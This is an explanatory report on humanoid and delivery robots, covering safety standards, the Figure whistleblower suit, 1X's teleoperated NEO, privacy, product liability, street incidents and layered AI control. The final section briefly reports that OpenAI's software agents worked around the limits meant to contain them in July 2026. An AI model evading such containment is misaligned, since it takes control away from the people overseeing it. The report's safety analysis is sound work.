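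A product that follows an officially recognized European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a project begun in March 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard. Until that standard is ready, makers can sell balancing robots in Europe, but they have to show in some other way that their designs are safe.

The regulation also requires an outside body to assess certain safety systems that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour." A humanoid may rely on a trained policy to stay upright during an emergency stop. It is debatable whether the rule covers a policy that no longer changes after training. If it does, a company like OpenAI would need outside approval for part of the robot's control software as well as its body.

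### Injuries and the lawsuit against Figure

On January 25, 1979, a machine that fetched parts from shelves killed a worker, Robert Williams, at a Ford plant in Michigan (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). Williams had gone in among the shelves because the automated system was not working properly. Pilot projects with humanoid robots create similar situations, since somebody has to approach the robot whenever it gets stuck.

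Humanoid robots have worked too few hours for anyone to calculate a reliable injury rate. Agility's 65,000 hours of operation equal about 31 years of full-time work by one person. Even if nobody had been hurt, the true rate could still be as high as one injury in about 22,000 hours, or one every ten working years. The robots also spent most of those hours behind barriers, so the record provides little evidence about the risk of working side by side with them.

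In the best-known legal claim, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him in September, days after his most direct safety complaints, and that he had warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull," according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that the complaint also alleges Figure rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

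Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure weakened a safety plan after showing it to prospective investors, according to Particle's *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing*. Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* adds that the claim about skull fractures refers to tests of Figure 02, the model used at BMW.

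Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, called the allegations false and said it would discredit them in court. Neither account is a court finding. A robot strong enough to lift 20 kilograms could plausibly break a bone, as many industrial machines can. It is harder to establish whether Figure's controls reliably prevented such an injury and whether the company ignored evidence that they did not. The lawsuit may not answer these questions, because California law can protect an employee who had reasonable cause to report a danger even if the report later proves wrong.

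## What stands between a factory robot and a home robot?

A home robot has to work reliably in places nobody has prepared for it, and no humanoid has yet shown that it can. A factory robot repeats a few movements and has a technician to restart it when it gets stuck, while a home robot would have to handle dozens of chores and unfamiliar objects around children and pets. The best-known attempt is NEO, a humanoid that 1X put on sale in October 2025. A year later, 1X was still promising the first deliveries, and a person had steered the robot through every task in its best-known press test.

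### What changes at the front door

At BMW, Figure's robots picked up the same three pieces of sheet metal all day. A kitchen holds hundreds of objects, many of them soft, slippery or breakable, and the family leaves them somewhere different each time. Cupboards, dishwashers and handles also vary from one kitchen to the next. A data center's owner can change the racks to suit a robot, but few families will rebuild their kitchen for one.

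Chores are also longer than they sound. *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid* (Crowe, 2025) breaks laundry down into seven steps: emptying pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting clothes away. As of November 2025, no one had shown a robot doing all of them. Even a robot that got each step right 99 percent of the time would finish only about 93 percent of loads without a mistake.

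A home robot that gets stuck while its owner is at work may stay stuck until the owner returns, and the owner may not know how to restart it safely. The maker can help remotely, but only by looking through the robot's cameras.

A family can't fence off its kitchen the way a factory can fence off a robot's work area. A toddler may grab the robot from behind, a cat may lie on the stairs, and a frail person may lean on the robot when it isn't braced. The contact limits engineers use for industrial robots were worked out for adult workers, not children.

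1X has tried to reduce the danger with a light, soft body. NEO weighs 30 kilograms, so in a fall from the same height it would release half the energy of a 60-kilogram robot. Its motors pull on tendons, which makes the joints yield when someone pushes them, and a soft polymer lattice covers it from head to toe. But 1X also says NEO can carry 25 kilograms, and padding wouldn't protect someone if the robot spilled a pan of boiling water on them.

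Homes are easier than factories in one way, because a slow robot doesn't hold up an assembly line. 1X expects owners to give NEO a list of chores, go out, and come home to a tidier house, so a robot that takes three hours to do an hour's work could still be worth having.

### NEO, from the advertisement to the kitchen

Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced in *NEO Home Robot* that NEO would cost $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, or $499 a month with later delivery. Deliveries were to start mainly in the United States and reach other countries from 2027. The announcement advertises laundry folding and tidying, but the functions it promises "from the first day" are opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off the lights at night. For a chore NEO doesn't know, the owner can book a "1X Expert," an employee who guides the robot remotely while it records training data.

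Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch. According to Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025), the robot nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt. DroneXL (2025) adds that it took more than a minute to get a bottle of water from the refrigerator and five minutes to load a few dishes, and that an operator in a virtual reality headset controlled everything it did.

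The test therefore measured NEO's body and remote controls, not its policy. NEO was slow even with a person controlling it, which suggests that its hands and balance were themselves limits. 1X has since improved the hands. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) describes a version with touch sensors, force control and water resistance, but considers reliable autonomy still missing.

1X has not published how much of NEO's work operators do. In October 2026, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* still described the robot as controlled by an operator wearing a headset. Crowe thinks 1X should sell NEO as a robot for remote cleaners to operate in homes, hotels and care facilities, and use recordings of their work to gradually make it autonomous.

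The rental price makes that hard. If an operator costs $25 an hour, a hypothetical but modest figure, the $499 monthly rent pays for 20 hours, or 40 minutes a day, and leaves nothing for the robot. At the speed Stern saw, 40 minutes is enough to fold 20 shirts. According to *1X*, a profile for investors (Segal, 2025), the company estimates that NEO could save its owner 2.3 hours a day. That would be a bargain at about $7 per hour saved, but only if the robot did nearly all the work by itself.

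Deliveries have come later than 1X once planned. Segal reports that the company planned to make thousands of robots in 2025, tens of thousands in 2026 and millions in 2028. 1X now makes NEO at a factory in Hayward, California, and aims to make 10,000 in the first year. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that the robots go through internal testing before any customer gets one. In 1X's *NEO Factory*, chief executive Bernt Børnich wrote that more employees needed NEOs at home and that work would continue until the product was ready for a general audience.

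The first private customers are supposed to receive their NEO robots by the end of 2026, according to heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on November 3 in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*. Segal wrote of "initial consumer deployments" in a September 2025 profile, but these were probably the early test users mentioned in the same profile.

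1X's agreement with EQT, which owns part of 1X, covers up to 10,000 robots for industry, but EQT did not place an order. In its announcement, 1X describes only a "shared intent" and leaves each company in EQT's portfolio to decide whether to buy. Still, 1X had publicly committed itself to home robots, and it was looking for factory customers before it had delivered a robot to a paying household.

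### Figure's home trials

Figure, by contrast, started in a car plant. In February 2025 its founder, Brett Adcock, said the company would begin early tests in homes that year, sooner than planned, because the new AI model controlling its robots had progressed quickly. In October 2025 the company introduced Figure 03, a robot designed for homes, with a washable fabric covering and wireless charging through its feet.

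In January 2026, Figure released a video of the robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for about four minutes without help. That is a longer stretch of real housework than Crowe had been able to find two months earlier, and a large advance on NEO, which did dishes under remote control. But Figure chose the kitchen and the recording. It does not appear to have published how many chores its robots attempted in people's homes, how many they finished, or how often someone had to intervene.

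### Can a robot work in a home it has never seen?

The model maker Physical Intelligence has tested this more systematically. In April 2025 it presented π0.5, a policy for two-armed robots on wheels. The company trained it on about 400 hours of recordings from robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes, plus a much larger amount of other data, such as recordings from other robots and labeled images from the web. It then had the robots put dishes in a sink, laundry in a basket and loose items in a drawer in homes that were not in the training data.

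The robots could often do these jobs. The researchers also varied the number of homes in the training data, and with about 100, the policy did roughly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. This suggests that a company making home robots needs data from hundreds of homes rather than from every customer's.

The scores gave partial credit, though, so a robot that moved three of four plates earned most of the points, even though a family would still have to move the last one. The robots had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with spills that their own arms hid from the camera. Some kept opening and closing the same drawer. The robots had no legs, so the tests didn't measure balance.

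A newer model, π0.7, cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer although its training data contained only two related examples, 钛媒体 reports. If that holds for other appliances, the variety of household equipment will be less of an obstacle than it looked in 2025. π0.7 also came close to professional operators on some tasks, but the operators themselves succeeded only 90.9 percent of the time with the same robot. This suggests that part of the problem lies in the grippers, cameras and controls, which a better model alone may not fix.

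1X argues that robots should go into homes early because they will learn most there. Segal explains that language models became capable by training on a huge variety of text, and Børnich expects varied households to do the same for robots. A factory supplies thousands of recordings of nearly the same movement. The argument is plausible, but companies don't need paying customers to collect such data. 1X can collect it in its employees' homes, and OpenAI pays people to record household tasks in a laboratory.

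1X also uses a World Model, a learned simulator that predicts from video what will happen if the robot makes a certain movement. Engineers can use it to compare policies on tasks that ordinary simulators handle badly, such as folding cloth or opening a drawer, without the risk of breaking real dishes. Segal notes that objects in its predictions sometimes change or behave unrealistically, so a policy that does well in the simulator still needs testing in a real kitchen.

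### One failure every five days

Suppose a robot does 20 tasks a day and succeeds at each one 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. The expected number of failures per day is:

20 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.2

That is one failure every five days on average, or 73 a year. The chance of a whole week without a failure is 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 24 percent. The table shows how these figures change with the success rate.

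| Success rate per task | Average failures at 20 tasks a day |
|---|---|
| 85.6% (π0.7 on some tasks) | About 3 a day |
| 90.9% (professional operators on those tasks) | About 2 a day |
| 99% | 1 every 5 days |
| 99.9% | 1 every 50 days |
| 99.99% | 1 every 500 days |

The first two rows only illustrate the scale, since an ordinary household's 20 tasks would differ from the ones Physical Intelligence chose.

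One failure every five days might be acceptable, depending on the failure. If the robot leaves a sock on the floor, the owner picks it up, but a pan left on a lit stove may burn the house down. Both lower the success rate by the same amount, so a family can't judge from that rate whether the robot is safe to leave alone.

To see how much this matters, divide the 73 yearly failures by what they cost, using invented but reasonable figures:

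| Kind of failure | Times per year | Cost each time | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished or badly done chore | 70 | $1 | $70 |
| Broken glass or plate | 2.9 | $10 | $29 |
| Flood or small fire | 0.1 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The flood or fire happens once in ten years and makes up about 0.1 percent of the failures, but it accounts for 95 percent of the cost. Halving floods and fires would save the owner $1,000 a year, compared with $35 for halving unfinished chores. Across 10,000 robots, 1X's target for its first year of production, the same rate would mean 1,000 floods or fires a year, or nearly three a day.

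A maker can improve safety without making the robot more skillful, by having it refuse jobs that involve flames, hot liquids, medicines or lifting a person. It also helps if the robot detects its own mistakes. If it cracks a dish, for example, stopping to send a message takes some time but is safer than putting away a dish that could cut someone.

Some of the people who would gain most from a home robot need it to do the riskier jobs. 1X hopes eventually to help elderly and disabled people, but it admits that it is still refining these uses, according to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*. Someone who can't bend down to pick up a dropped pill would also struggle to correct the robot if it brought the wrong one.

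### Who else can see inside?

NEO has cameras in its head and, according to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*, four microphones. Unlike a security camera, which watches one room from one angle, a robot that tidies up goes into every room, opens drawers and looks closely at what is in them. It could record prescriptions, bank letters, and the times when nobody is home.

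Koetsier describes how 1X employees use rejected NEO heads, without bodies, at home. In a company video, someone asks one of these heads to pick a movie, and it finds and plays *The Lord of the Rings* on Apple TV. Koetsier suggests that the head may prove as useful as the hands. If so, families may have its cameras and microphones in their living rooms well before the robot can do much housework.

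The remote operator is a more immediate concern, because a stranger sees the home live. Børnich told Stern that buyers of the first robots have to accept this. He said of recordings, "If we don’t have your data, we can’t make the product better."

1X promises several privacy protections. According to The Robot Report, owners can mark "no-go" zones for the robot, and the system can blur people's faces. AI News reports that the operators work in the United States and must get the owner's consent each time they connect. These measures would prevent much casual snooping, but blurring faces doesn't hide voices, bodies or a letter on the desk. The owner's consent also doesn't cover cleaners or guests, including children. California, for example, generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before someone records it.

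Training data can leak even when no operator misbehaves during a session. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that workers labeling images for iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had posted some of them in online groups, including one of a woman on a toilet. The images came from special test machines whose users had agreed to share data, but presumably not to have it posted online. A humanoid has a higher viewpoint and would record far more.

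Processing data inside the robot reduces the privacy risk. As Segal described it in 2025, 1X's Redwood policy runs on a computer inside NEO, so the robot can in principle move around without sending video to the company. Spoken commands still go to a language model outside the robot. When someone operates the robot remotely, it has to send video out, so a household has less privacy if its robot often needs help.

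A security breach can also do more harm when the machine has hands. An intruder who takes over a smart speaker can listen, but one who takes over NEO might be able to open the front door from the inside, since opening doors is among the first things 1X promises it will do.

Customers may worry less about a home robot's effect on their privacy than critics expect. Crowe cites Kyle Vogt, cofounder of the robotaxi company Cruise, who points out that people got used to Airbnb and Uber despite early privacy worries. Vogt is now developing a home robot, so he has an interest in customers accepting them. OpenAI has published no privacy terms for a home robot and has not said whether remote operators would help run one.

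### Which rules protect a family?

Workplace safety law requires employers to manage a robot's dangers. A family has no safety officer, so consumer law holds the companies that make and sell a home robot responsible for more of its safety.

In the United States, no agency has to approve a household robot's safety before it goes on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has no mandatory standard for humanoids, but it can seek a recall. A company must report any defect that could create a substantial hazard, generally within 24 hours of learning about it. An injured person can also sue under state law, usually over a manufacturing defect, an unsafe design, or a failure to warn about a danger. In most states, a person injured by a manufacturing defect doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

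These categories are harder to apply to a robot policy. If the gearbox cracks, an engineer can show the court the crack. If the robot drops a kettle because it misjudged the handle, every part may be working as designed. If a remote operator drops the kettle, the case may be about the company's negligence rather than a defect in the robot.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, written with software in mind, replaces one from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. 1X plans to expand beyond the United States from 2027, so any NEO it sells in the EU should fall under the directive.

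The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a product has to show that it was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The damage can be physical injury, medically recognized psychological injury, broken property or the loss of personal data files. A company is also responsible for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply necessary security updates. This matters for a robot that 1X says will gain abilities "with every software update."

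A family could hardly prove what went wrong inside a neural network, so the directive eases the burden of proof. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If the maker is outside the EU, the claimant can seek compensation from the importer. However, a breach of privacy doesn't count as damage under the directive, so someone whose recordings leaked would have to rely on data protection law.

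Other EU rules apply before anyone gets hurt. The Machinery Regulation covers robots for consumers as well as factories. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to sellers since December 2024, fills gaps in more specific laws. It requires companies to consider how children and older people might use a product, and what happens if the product keeps learning. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, is the closest technical guide for home use.

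### How long will it take?

Among people selling robots, Børnich is the most optimistic. Humanoid.guide's *1X opens California factory, aims for 10,000 Neo humanoid units* reports that he told Bloomberg humanoids would reach critical mass in society within about two years. Koetsier reports that worldwide humanoid shipments rose 272 percent in the first half of 2026, which gives the claim some support, though most of the robots went to factories, research programs and exhibitions. 1X's own record is a reason for doubt, because the company had planned to be making tens of thousands of NEOs by now.

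Several prominent roboticists expect a much longer wait. Rodney Brooks, a cofounder of iRobot, argued in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots cannot learn skilled handling mainly from video, because human hands depend on touch, which video doesn't record. He also advised people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size walking robot. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the same year of a "100,000-year data gap," the time a person would need to read the text that trains a language model. Robots have no comparable supply of training data, and Goldberg did not expect humanoids to catch up within ten years.

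These are serious objections from people who have built robots for decades, but some of the evidence has since changed. Hands like NEO's new ones can record touch, and π0.7 needed very few examples to use an appliance. If policies can transfer skills to new tasks, the gap between the amount of robot data and text data matters less than its size suggests. Neither development shows that a robot can work in a home for months without making a dangerous mistake. Showing that would take many hours of use because such mistakes are rare events.

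Altman wants everyone to have a personal robot, but like the skeptics, he thinks humanoids are unlikely to enter ordinary homes soon. Segal cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of 8 million humanoids in the United States by 2040 and 63 million by 2050, including those at work. With about 130 million American households, that would be at most one robot for every 16 homes in 2040 and one for every two in 2050.

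OpenAI's Startup Fund still owns shares in 1X, and eWeek reports that 1X's home robot, NEO, uses a mix of OpenAI's models and 1X's own. 钛媒体 points out that a personal robot from OpenAI would compete directly with NEO, and that 1X may have to decide whether to drop OpenAI's models for its own, as Figure did in 2025. Until OpenAI has its own home robot, NEO's first customers may provide the best evidence of how OpenAI's models perform in one.

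## Why would public streets come later?

A robot's maker does not control a street or the people on it, and there may be nobody nearby to help when the robot gets stuck. Still, American companies run thousands of wheeled delivery robots on sidewalks, and Chinese police have put a few dozen human-shaped machines at intersections, most of them on wheels. Walking humanoids have appeared mainly at races, shows and guarded events. Given this record, Altman's "few more years" seems fairly realistic for limited, supervised work but optimistic for humanoids that go around a city alone.

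### What a street adds

A warehouse worker gets training before working near a robot, and a family chooses to buy one. A passerby has had no training and made no such choice, and may be a toddler, a blind person or someone running for a bus. Keeping a safe distance is also hard, because many sidewalks are narrower than the almost 3 meters the industrial formula calls for between a person and a humanoid walking toward them.

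On public streets, the ground changes with every curb, tree root and patch of ice. If a walking robot falls while crossing a road, it lies in traffic until someone picks it up, which a remote operator can't do.

People may also steal or damage a robot. In 2015, vandals in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a Canadian robot that relied on strangers for lifts, two weeks into its trip across the United States. A $20,000 humanoid is a more tempting target, and it could hurt someone if it moved while they were grabbing it.

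### Delivery robots on sidewalks

A large robot fleet does not prove that a company has a good business. Serve Robotics, which split off from Uber, had deployed 2,000 delivery robots in 20 American cities by the end of 2025 (Serve Robotics, 2026). Its revenue in the last quarter of that year was $0.9 million, or about $450 per robot, though many robots may have arrived late in the quarter.

In a Chicago trial, Serve and its competitor Coco run about 100 robots, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. Serve's robots routinely drive themselves, while Coco's rely more on people, CBS News reports. Human monitors can step in when a robot has trouble. Both companies say their robots never exceed 5 miles per hour, and their permits require them to report injuries.

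The companies reported a handful of safety incidents in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk, according to GovTech. Josh Robertson, a resident who started a petition to pause the trial, has received about 850 reports of collisions, injuries and blocked sidewalks, according to a local news story reposted on longform.social. Neither number gives a reliable accident rate, because the companies count their own incidents and Robertson's form attracts people who already dislike the robots. The two sides may also count different things. A blocked sidewalk is a serious problem for someone in a wheelchair even without a collision.

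In March 2026, two robots shattered the glass of Chicago bus shelters. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said the company immediately began changing how its robots behave near shelters. The fix was sensible, but it came after the damage, and a city has many other kinds of objects. A software mistake, unlike one person's, can also affect a whole fleet. On August 31, several Coco robots rerouted simultaneously as they left their station and blocked a sidewalk. Coco blamed a "deployment error," according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

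Some of the injuries elsewhere are worse. A cyclist in Los Angeles suffered a head injury and a broken collarbone, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026). InternetUA's *Робот спричинив ДТП і втік* (2026) reports that a 73-year-old woman in Arizona is suing the delivery robot maker Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down and kept ramming her as she tried to get up.

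### The bus in Tallinn

On October 26, 2026, a Starship robot entered a crosswalk against a red light in Tallinn, Estonia. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The bus also hit the robot. Tallinn's transport company says the robot left the scene. Starship disputes this, saying its data show the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

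Starship blamed the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. It stopped sending robots through the junction while it investigated.

The injured passengers never touched the robot and may not have seen it. A lighter body, softer padding or a limit on contact force would not have helped them, because the driver's reaction caused their injuries. A humanoid could cause the same kind of accident by stepping off a curb at the wrong moment.

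### Human-shaped robots in public

Traffic police in China probably run the largest street deployment of human-shaped robots. Hangzhou put 15 of them on duty on May 1, 2026. They are 1.88 meters tall, with arms, a police cap and a reflective vest, but roll on four wheels, according to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). They make hand signals in time with the traffic lights and warn cyclists without helmets. If a cyclist ignores three warnings, the system passes the case to the police.

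SUPCON, the maker, says the robots move between preset positions without remote control from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). The company says nearly 50 now work in about eight cities and expects almost 200 by the end of the year. Reuters could not verify the company's claim that violations had fallen by more than 40 percent. SUPCON concedes that strong sun, rain and extreme temperatures can affect the sensors.

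The Hangzhou squad had worked only 647.7 hours by late June. If that total covers all 15 robots over eight weeks, each worked about 45 minutes a day, far less than an 11-hour shift. An officer was also working across the intersection when People's Daily visited.

Walking robots have had shorter assignments. Zhang (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* that DR02 humanoids from the Hangzhou company DEEP Robotics joined a patrol team at the city's marathon on November 1. The company says the DR02 patrols preset routes autonomously and can withstand heavy rain. One day beside police officers is weak evidence of how it would perform alone.

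Race results show how quickly humanoid robots' walking has improved. At Beijing's first humanoid half-marathon, in 2025, operators guided most robots throughout, and only six teams finished, each taking more than two and a half hours. In April 2026, an autonomous robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). Its average speed was 25 kilometers per hour. A remotely controlled Honor robot finished sooner, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but its time was multiplied by 1.2 under the race rules, CGTN (2026) reports. Nearly 40 percent of the robots could run autonomously, and staff followed in vehicles to help with batteries.

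The Beijing half marathon course had slopes and sharp turns, but no cross traffic or pedestrians in the lane. Even so, one robot fell at the start line, according to WYSU (2026), an American public radio station. China Daily's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon* reports that an Honor robot hit a barricade in the final sprint, fell, and needed help from staff to finish.

The most worrying accident happened at a children's show in Xinjiang, in western China, where a Unitree G1 humanoid struck a child, according to Life.ru's *Робот случайно ударил ребёнка во время шоу в Китае* (2026). The robot was performing a martial-arts routine and kicked the child in the stomach. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, indicates that the incident ended well. Engineers said the robot was working "as intended," according to Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small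 Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*. If they are right, better balance would not have prevented the kick, because the robot carried out its routine correctly without taking account of who was standing in front of it.

| Robot | Body | Control | Reported accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve and Coco, American cities | Wheels | Serve mostly autonomous, Coco less so; remote monitors | Broken bus shelters; injuries in Los Angeles |
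| Starship, Tallinn | Wheels | Autonomous | Up to nine bus passengers hurt |
| SUPCON traffic robots, China | Human upper body on wheels | Autonomous between preset positions; police can monitor and dispatch them | None found |
| DR02, Hangzhou Marathon | Legs | Autonomous on preset routes, beside police | None found |
| Beijing half-marathon robots | Legs | Nearly 40 percent autonomous, the rest remotely controlled; staff followed | Falls and collisions with barriers |
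| Unitree G1, Xinjiang show | Legs | Not reported | Kicked a child |

### Is a walking robot allowed on the sidewalk?

More than 20 American states have laws on "personal delivery devices," and their limits vary widely. The table applies three of these laws, as originally passed, to the weights of three humanoids that are on sale, at work or due soon: 1X's NEO (30 kilograms), Figure 02 (70) and Agility's Digit 5 (129).

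| State law | Weight limit without cargo | Sidewalk speed limit | Light enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2017 | 50 pounds (23 kg) | 10 mph | None |
| Washington, 2019 | 120 pounds (54 kg) | 6 mph | NEO |
| Pennsylvania, 2020 | 550 pounds (249 kg) | 12 mph | All three |

Besides limiting weight, these laws define a device by its purpose, which is carrying goods. A humanoid delivering a parcel might qualify in Pennsylvania, but the same robot walking to a repair job probably would not. That wouldn't automatically make it illegal, but it would be unclear whether the robot counts as a pedestrian, a vehicle or an obstruction. Few companies would want to send out a fleet before a city had decided.

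Cities can be much stricter than states. In December 2017, San Francisco, OpenAI's home city, limited each company to three delivery robots on test permits, at no more than 3 miles per hour and with an operator within 30 feet. Toronto banned sidewalk robots in 2021. Chicago's trial ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts, and more than 3,600 people have signed the petition against the robots. Popular Science reports that one Chicago alderman, Daniel La Spata, temporarily banned both companies from his ward. According to his own statement, he let Coco stay in its existing area and only blocked further expansion, after 83.7 percent of the residents who responded strongly opposed it.

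Europe has no common traffic rule for sidewalk robots. Estonia legalized them in 2017, but operators in Germany have generally needed special permission. The EU's Machinery Regulation will govern how a company builds a humanoid, but national traffic law decides where the robot may walk. If police used a humanoid to recognize faces in a crowd, the EU's AI Act, which bans most live facial recognition by police in public, would also apply.

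China has relied on local trials. Since 2021, a test zone in Beijing has treated small driverless delivery vehicles much like bicycles. China appears to have no national traffic category for walking robots. The Hangzhou robots hardly needed one, because the traffic police helped develop them and supervise their work. A private company sending humanoids through the same intersection would not have that advantage.

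### What driverless taxis suggest

Driverless taxis are the closest example of AI-controlled machines that went from demonstrations to ordinary use among the public. Google started its self-driving car project, now Waymo, in 2009. In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of its cars. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, five years after that ride, and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, almost nine years after it.

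California made companies test self-driving cars in stages, first with a safety driver who could take over, then without one. They needed further permits to carry paying passengers. They also had to report collisions to the state, and since 2021 federal regulators have required crash reports too.

One accident can undo years of this work. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car struck her and stopped. It had not detected that she was underneath, so it then pulled toward the curb, which is normally the safe thing to do after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

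A humanoid maker would have trouble copying the safety driver. An escort can carry a stop button, but stopping a walking robot may make it fall, and an escort for every robot costs about as much as sending a person to do the job. Without escorts, the evidence builds up slowly. If a fleet works *T* hours without a serious injury, the 95 percent upper limit on the true injury rate is about 3/*T*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million hours would therefore take 3 million hours without a serious injury. A hundred robots working ten hours a day would need more than eight years to reach that total. A thousand would need ten months, but a city may not allow that many before it has seen the evidence.

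In other ways the comparison is too pessimistic. A two-ton car at 30 miles per hour carries about 180,000 joules of energy, nearly 400 times as much as a 60-kilogram humanoid releases when it topples. Because the humanoid can do less damage, regulators could reasonably accept less evidence that it is safe. OpenAI would also start with far better AI than Google had in 2009.

Unlike taxis, though, humanoids lack an obvious job on the street. Roads also have lanes, signals and licensing rules, while people on a sidewalk walk in any direction. Wheeled robots already deliver food, and legs would help mainly with the last few steps to the door. Ford and Agility tried that idea in 2019, when they showed Digit carrying packages from a van to a doorstep, but seven years later Digit moves totes in warehouses.

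### Does "a few years longer" fit?

The timing depends on what the robots would do. Humanoids already patrol a marathon on preset routes with police beside them. OpenAI could plausibly put one on a street in a similar role by 2029 or 2030, two or three years after its planned demonstration, or it might do so sooner at a single event.

Unescorted work in an ordinary crowd is likely to take longer. If OpenAI's 2027 demonstration were as advanced as the Austin ride and progress then matched Waymo's pace, the first public service would begin in 2032, in one favorable city. A prototype on a stage would be much less advanced than Mahan's car in Austin, which drove through real traffic with nobody at the wheel. Faster progress in AI could shorten the wait, but getting permits and building up hours of safe operation would still take time, and OpenAI has not named any street job that would justify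 starting early.

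## What changes when a general AI model controls the body?

With a general AI model in control, a robot can take requests in everyday language and work out the steps for itself. It can also carry out a harmful plan flawlessly, a new kind of mistake that light curtains and force limits won't catch. In tests, models have become much better at recognizing such dangers since 2025. Yet Google DeepMind, which publishes unusually detailed results, still tells customers not to use its robot models where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Another concern is that in July 2026, OpenAI's software agents worked around the limits meant to contain them.

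### Three layers and one request

Engineers usually divide control of such a robot into layers. The top layer, the planner, is a general model trained on text and images that interprets the request and breaks it into steps. The robot policy turns each step into movements. A simple safety controller monitors a few measurements, such as the distance to the nearest person, and can overrule both.

DeepMind's latest system separates the planner from the policy in this way. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner watches live video, hands the movement to a policy and tracks whether each step has worked. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes an Apollo 2 humanoid that was asked to put a watering can in a bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walked to the table, picked up the can and carried it over.

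A separate controller often handles balance. In *CLIFT* (2026), which used a Unitree G1, the policy sets angles for the arms and hands and a walking speed and direction for the legs. The controller turns these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright. The policy plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and makes a new plan only after finishing the old one. A person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers about 2.6 meters in that time, so a faster system has to detect people.

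If a parent asks a home robot to put the cleaning supplies away, the planner might choose a low, unlocked cupboard where a toddler later finds the drain cleaner. Or it might choose a safe cupboard, but the policy grips the bottle by a loose cap and spills it. The safety controller could also fail if its sensors don't detect the toddler crawling behind the cupboard door. Even a perfect safety controller would not prevent the first accident, because it measures distance, speed and force and has no information about what is in the bottle.

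DeepMind's results suggest that both upper layers still fail often. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a software company's blog post, lists scores from DeepMind's charts. The planner scored 60 percent when it directed a real robot policy and 74 percent when it directed a person operating the robot remotely. The policy's clumsiness probably explains the difference, and the planner's own mistakes may explain much of the 26 percent shortfall that remained with a human operator. The planner also correctly judged how far a task had progressed in only 57.4 percent of cases, though it had to choose among five levels and may often have missed by just one.

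OpenAI says its general-purpose models can control robots directly, so it might use fewer control layers. If one model both plans and controls movement, less information would be lost between the two steps, but engineers would also lose a convenient point at which to check the plan before the robot acts on it.

### Testing whether a model recognizes danger

Semantic safety means recognizing when context makes an action harmful, even if it causes no collision. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a DeepMind technical report, describes it as following the countless common-sense rules of working around people. Nobody could write all of these rules into a safety controller, so developers rely on the general model to follow them.

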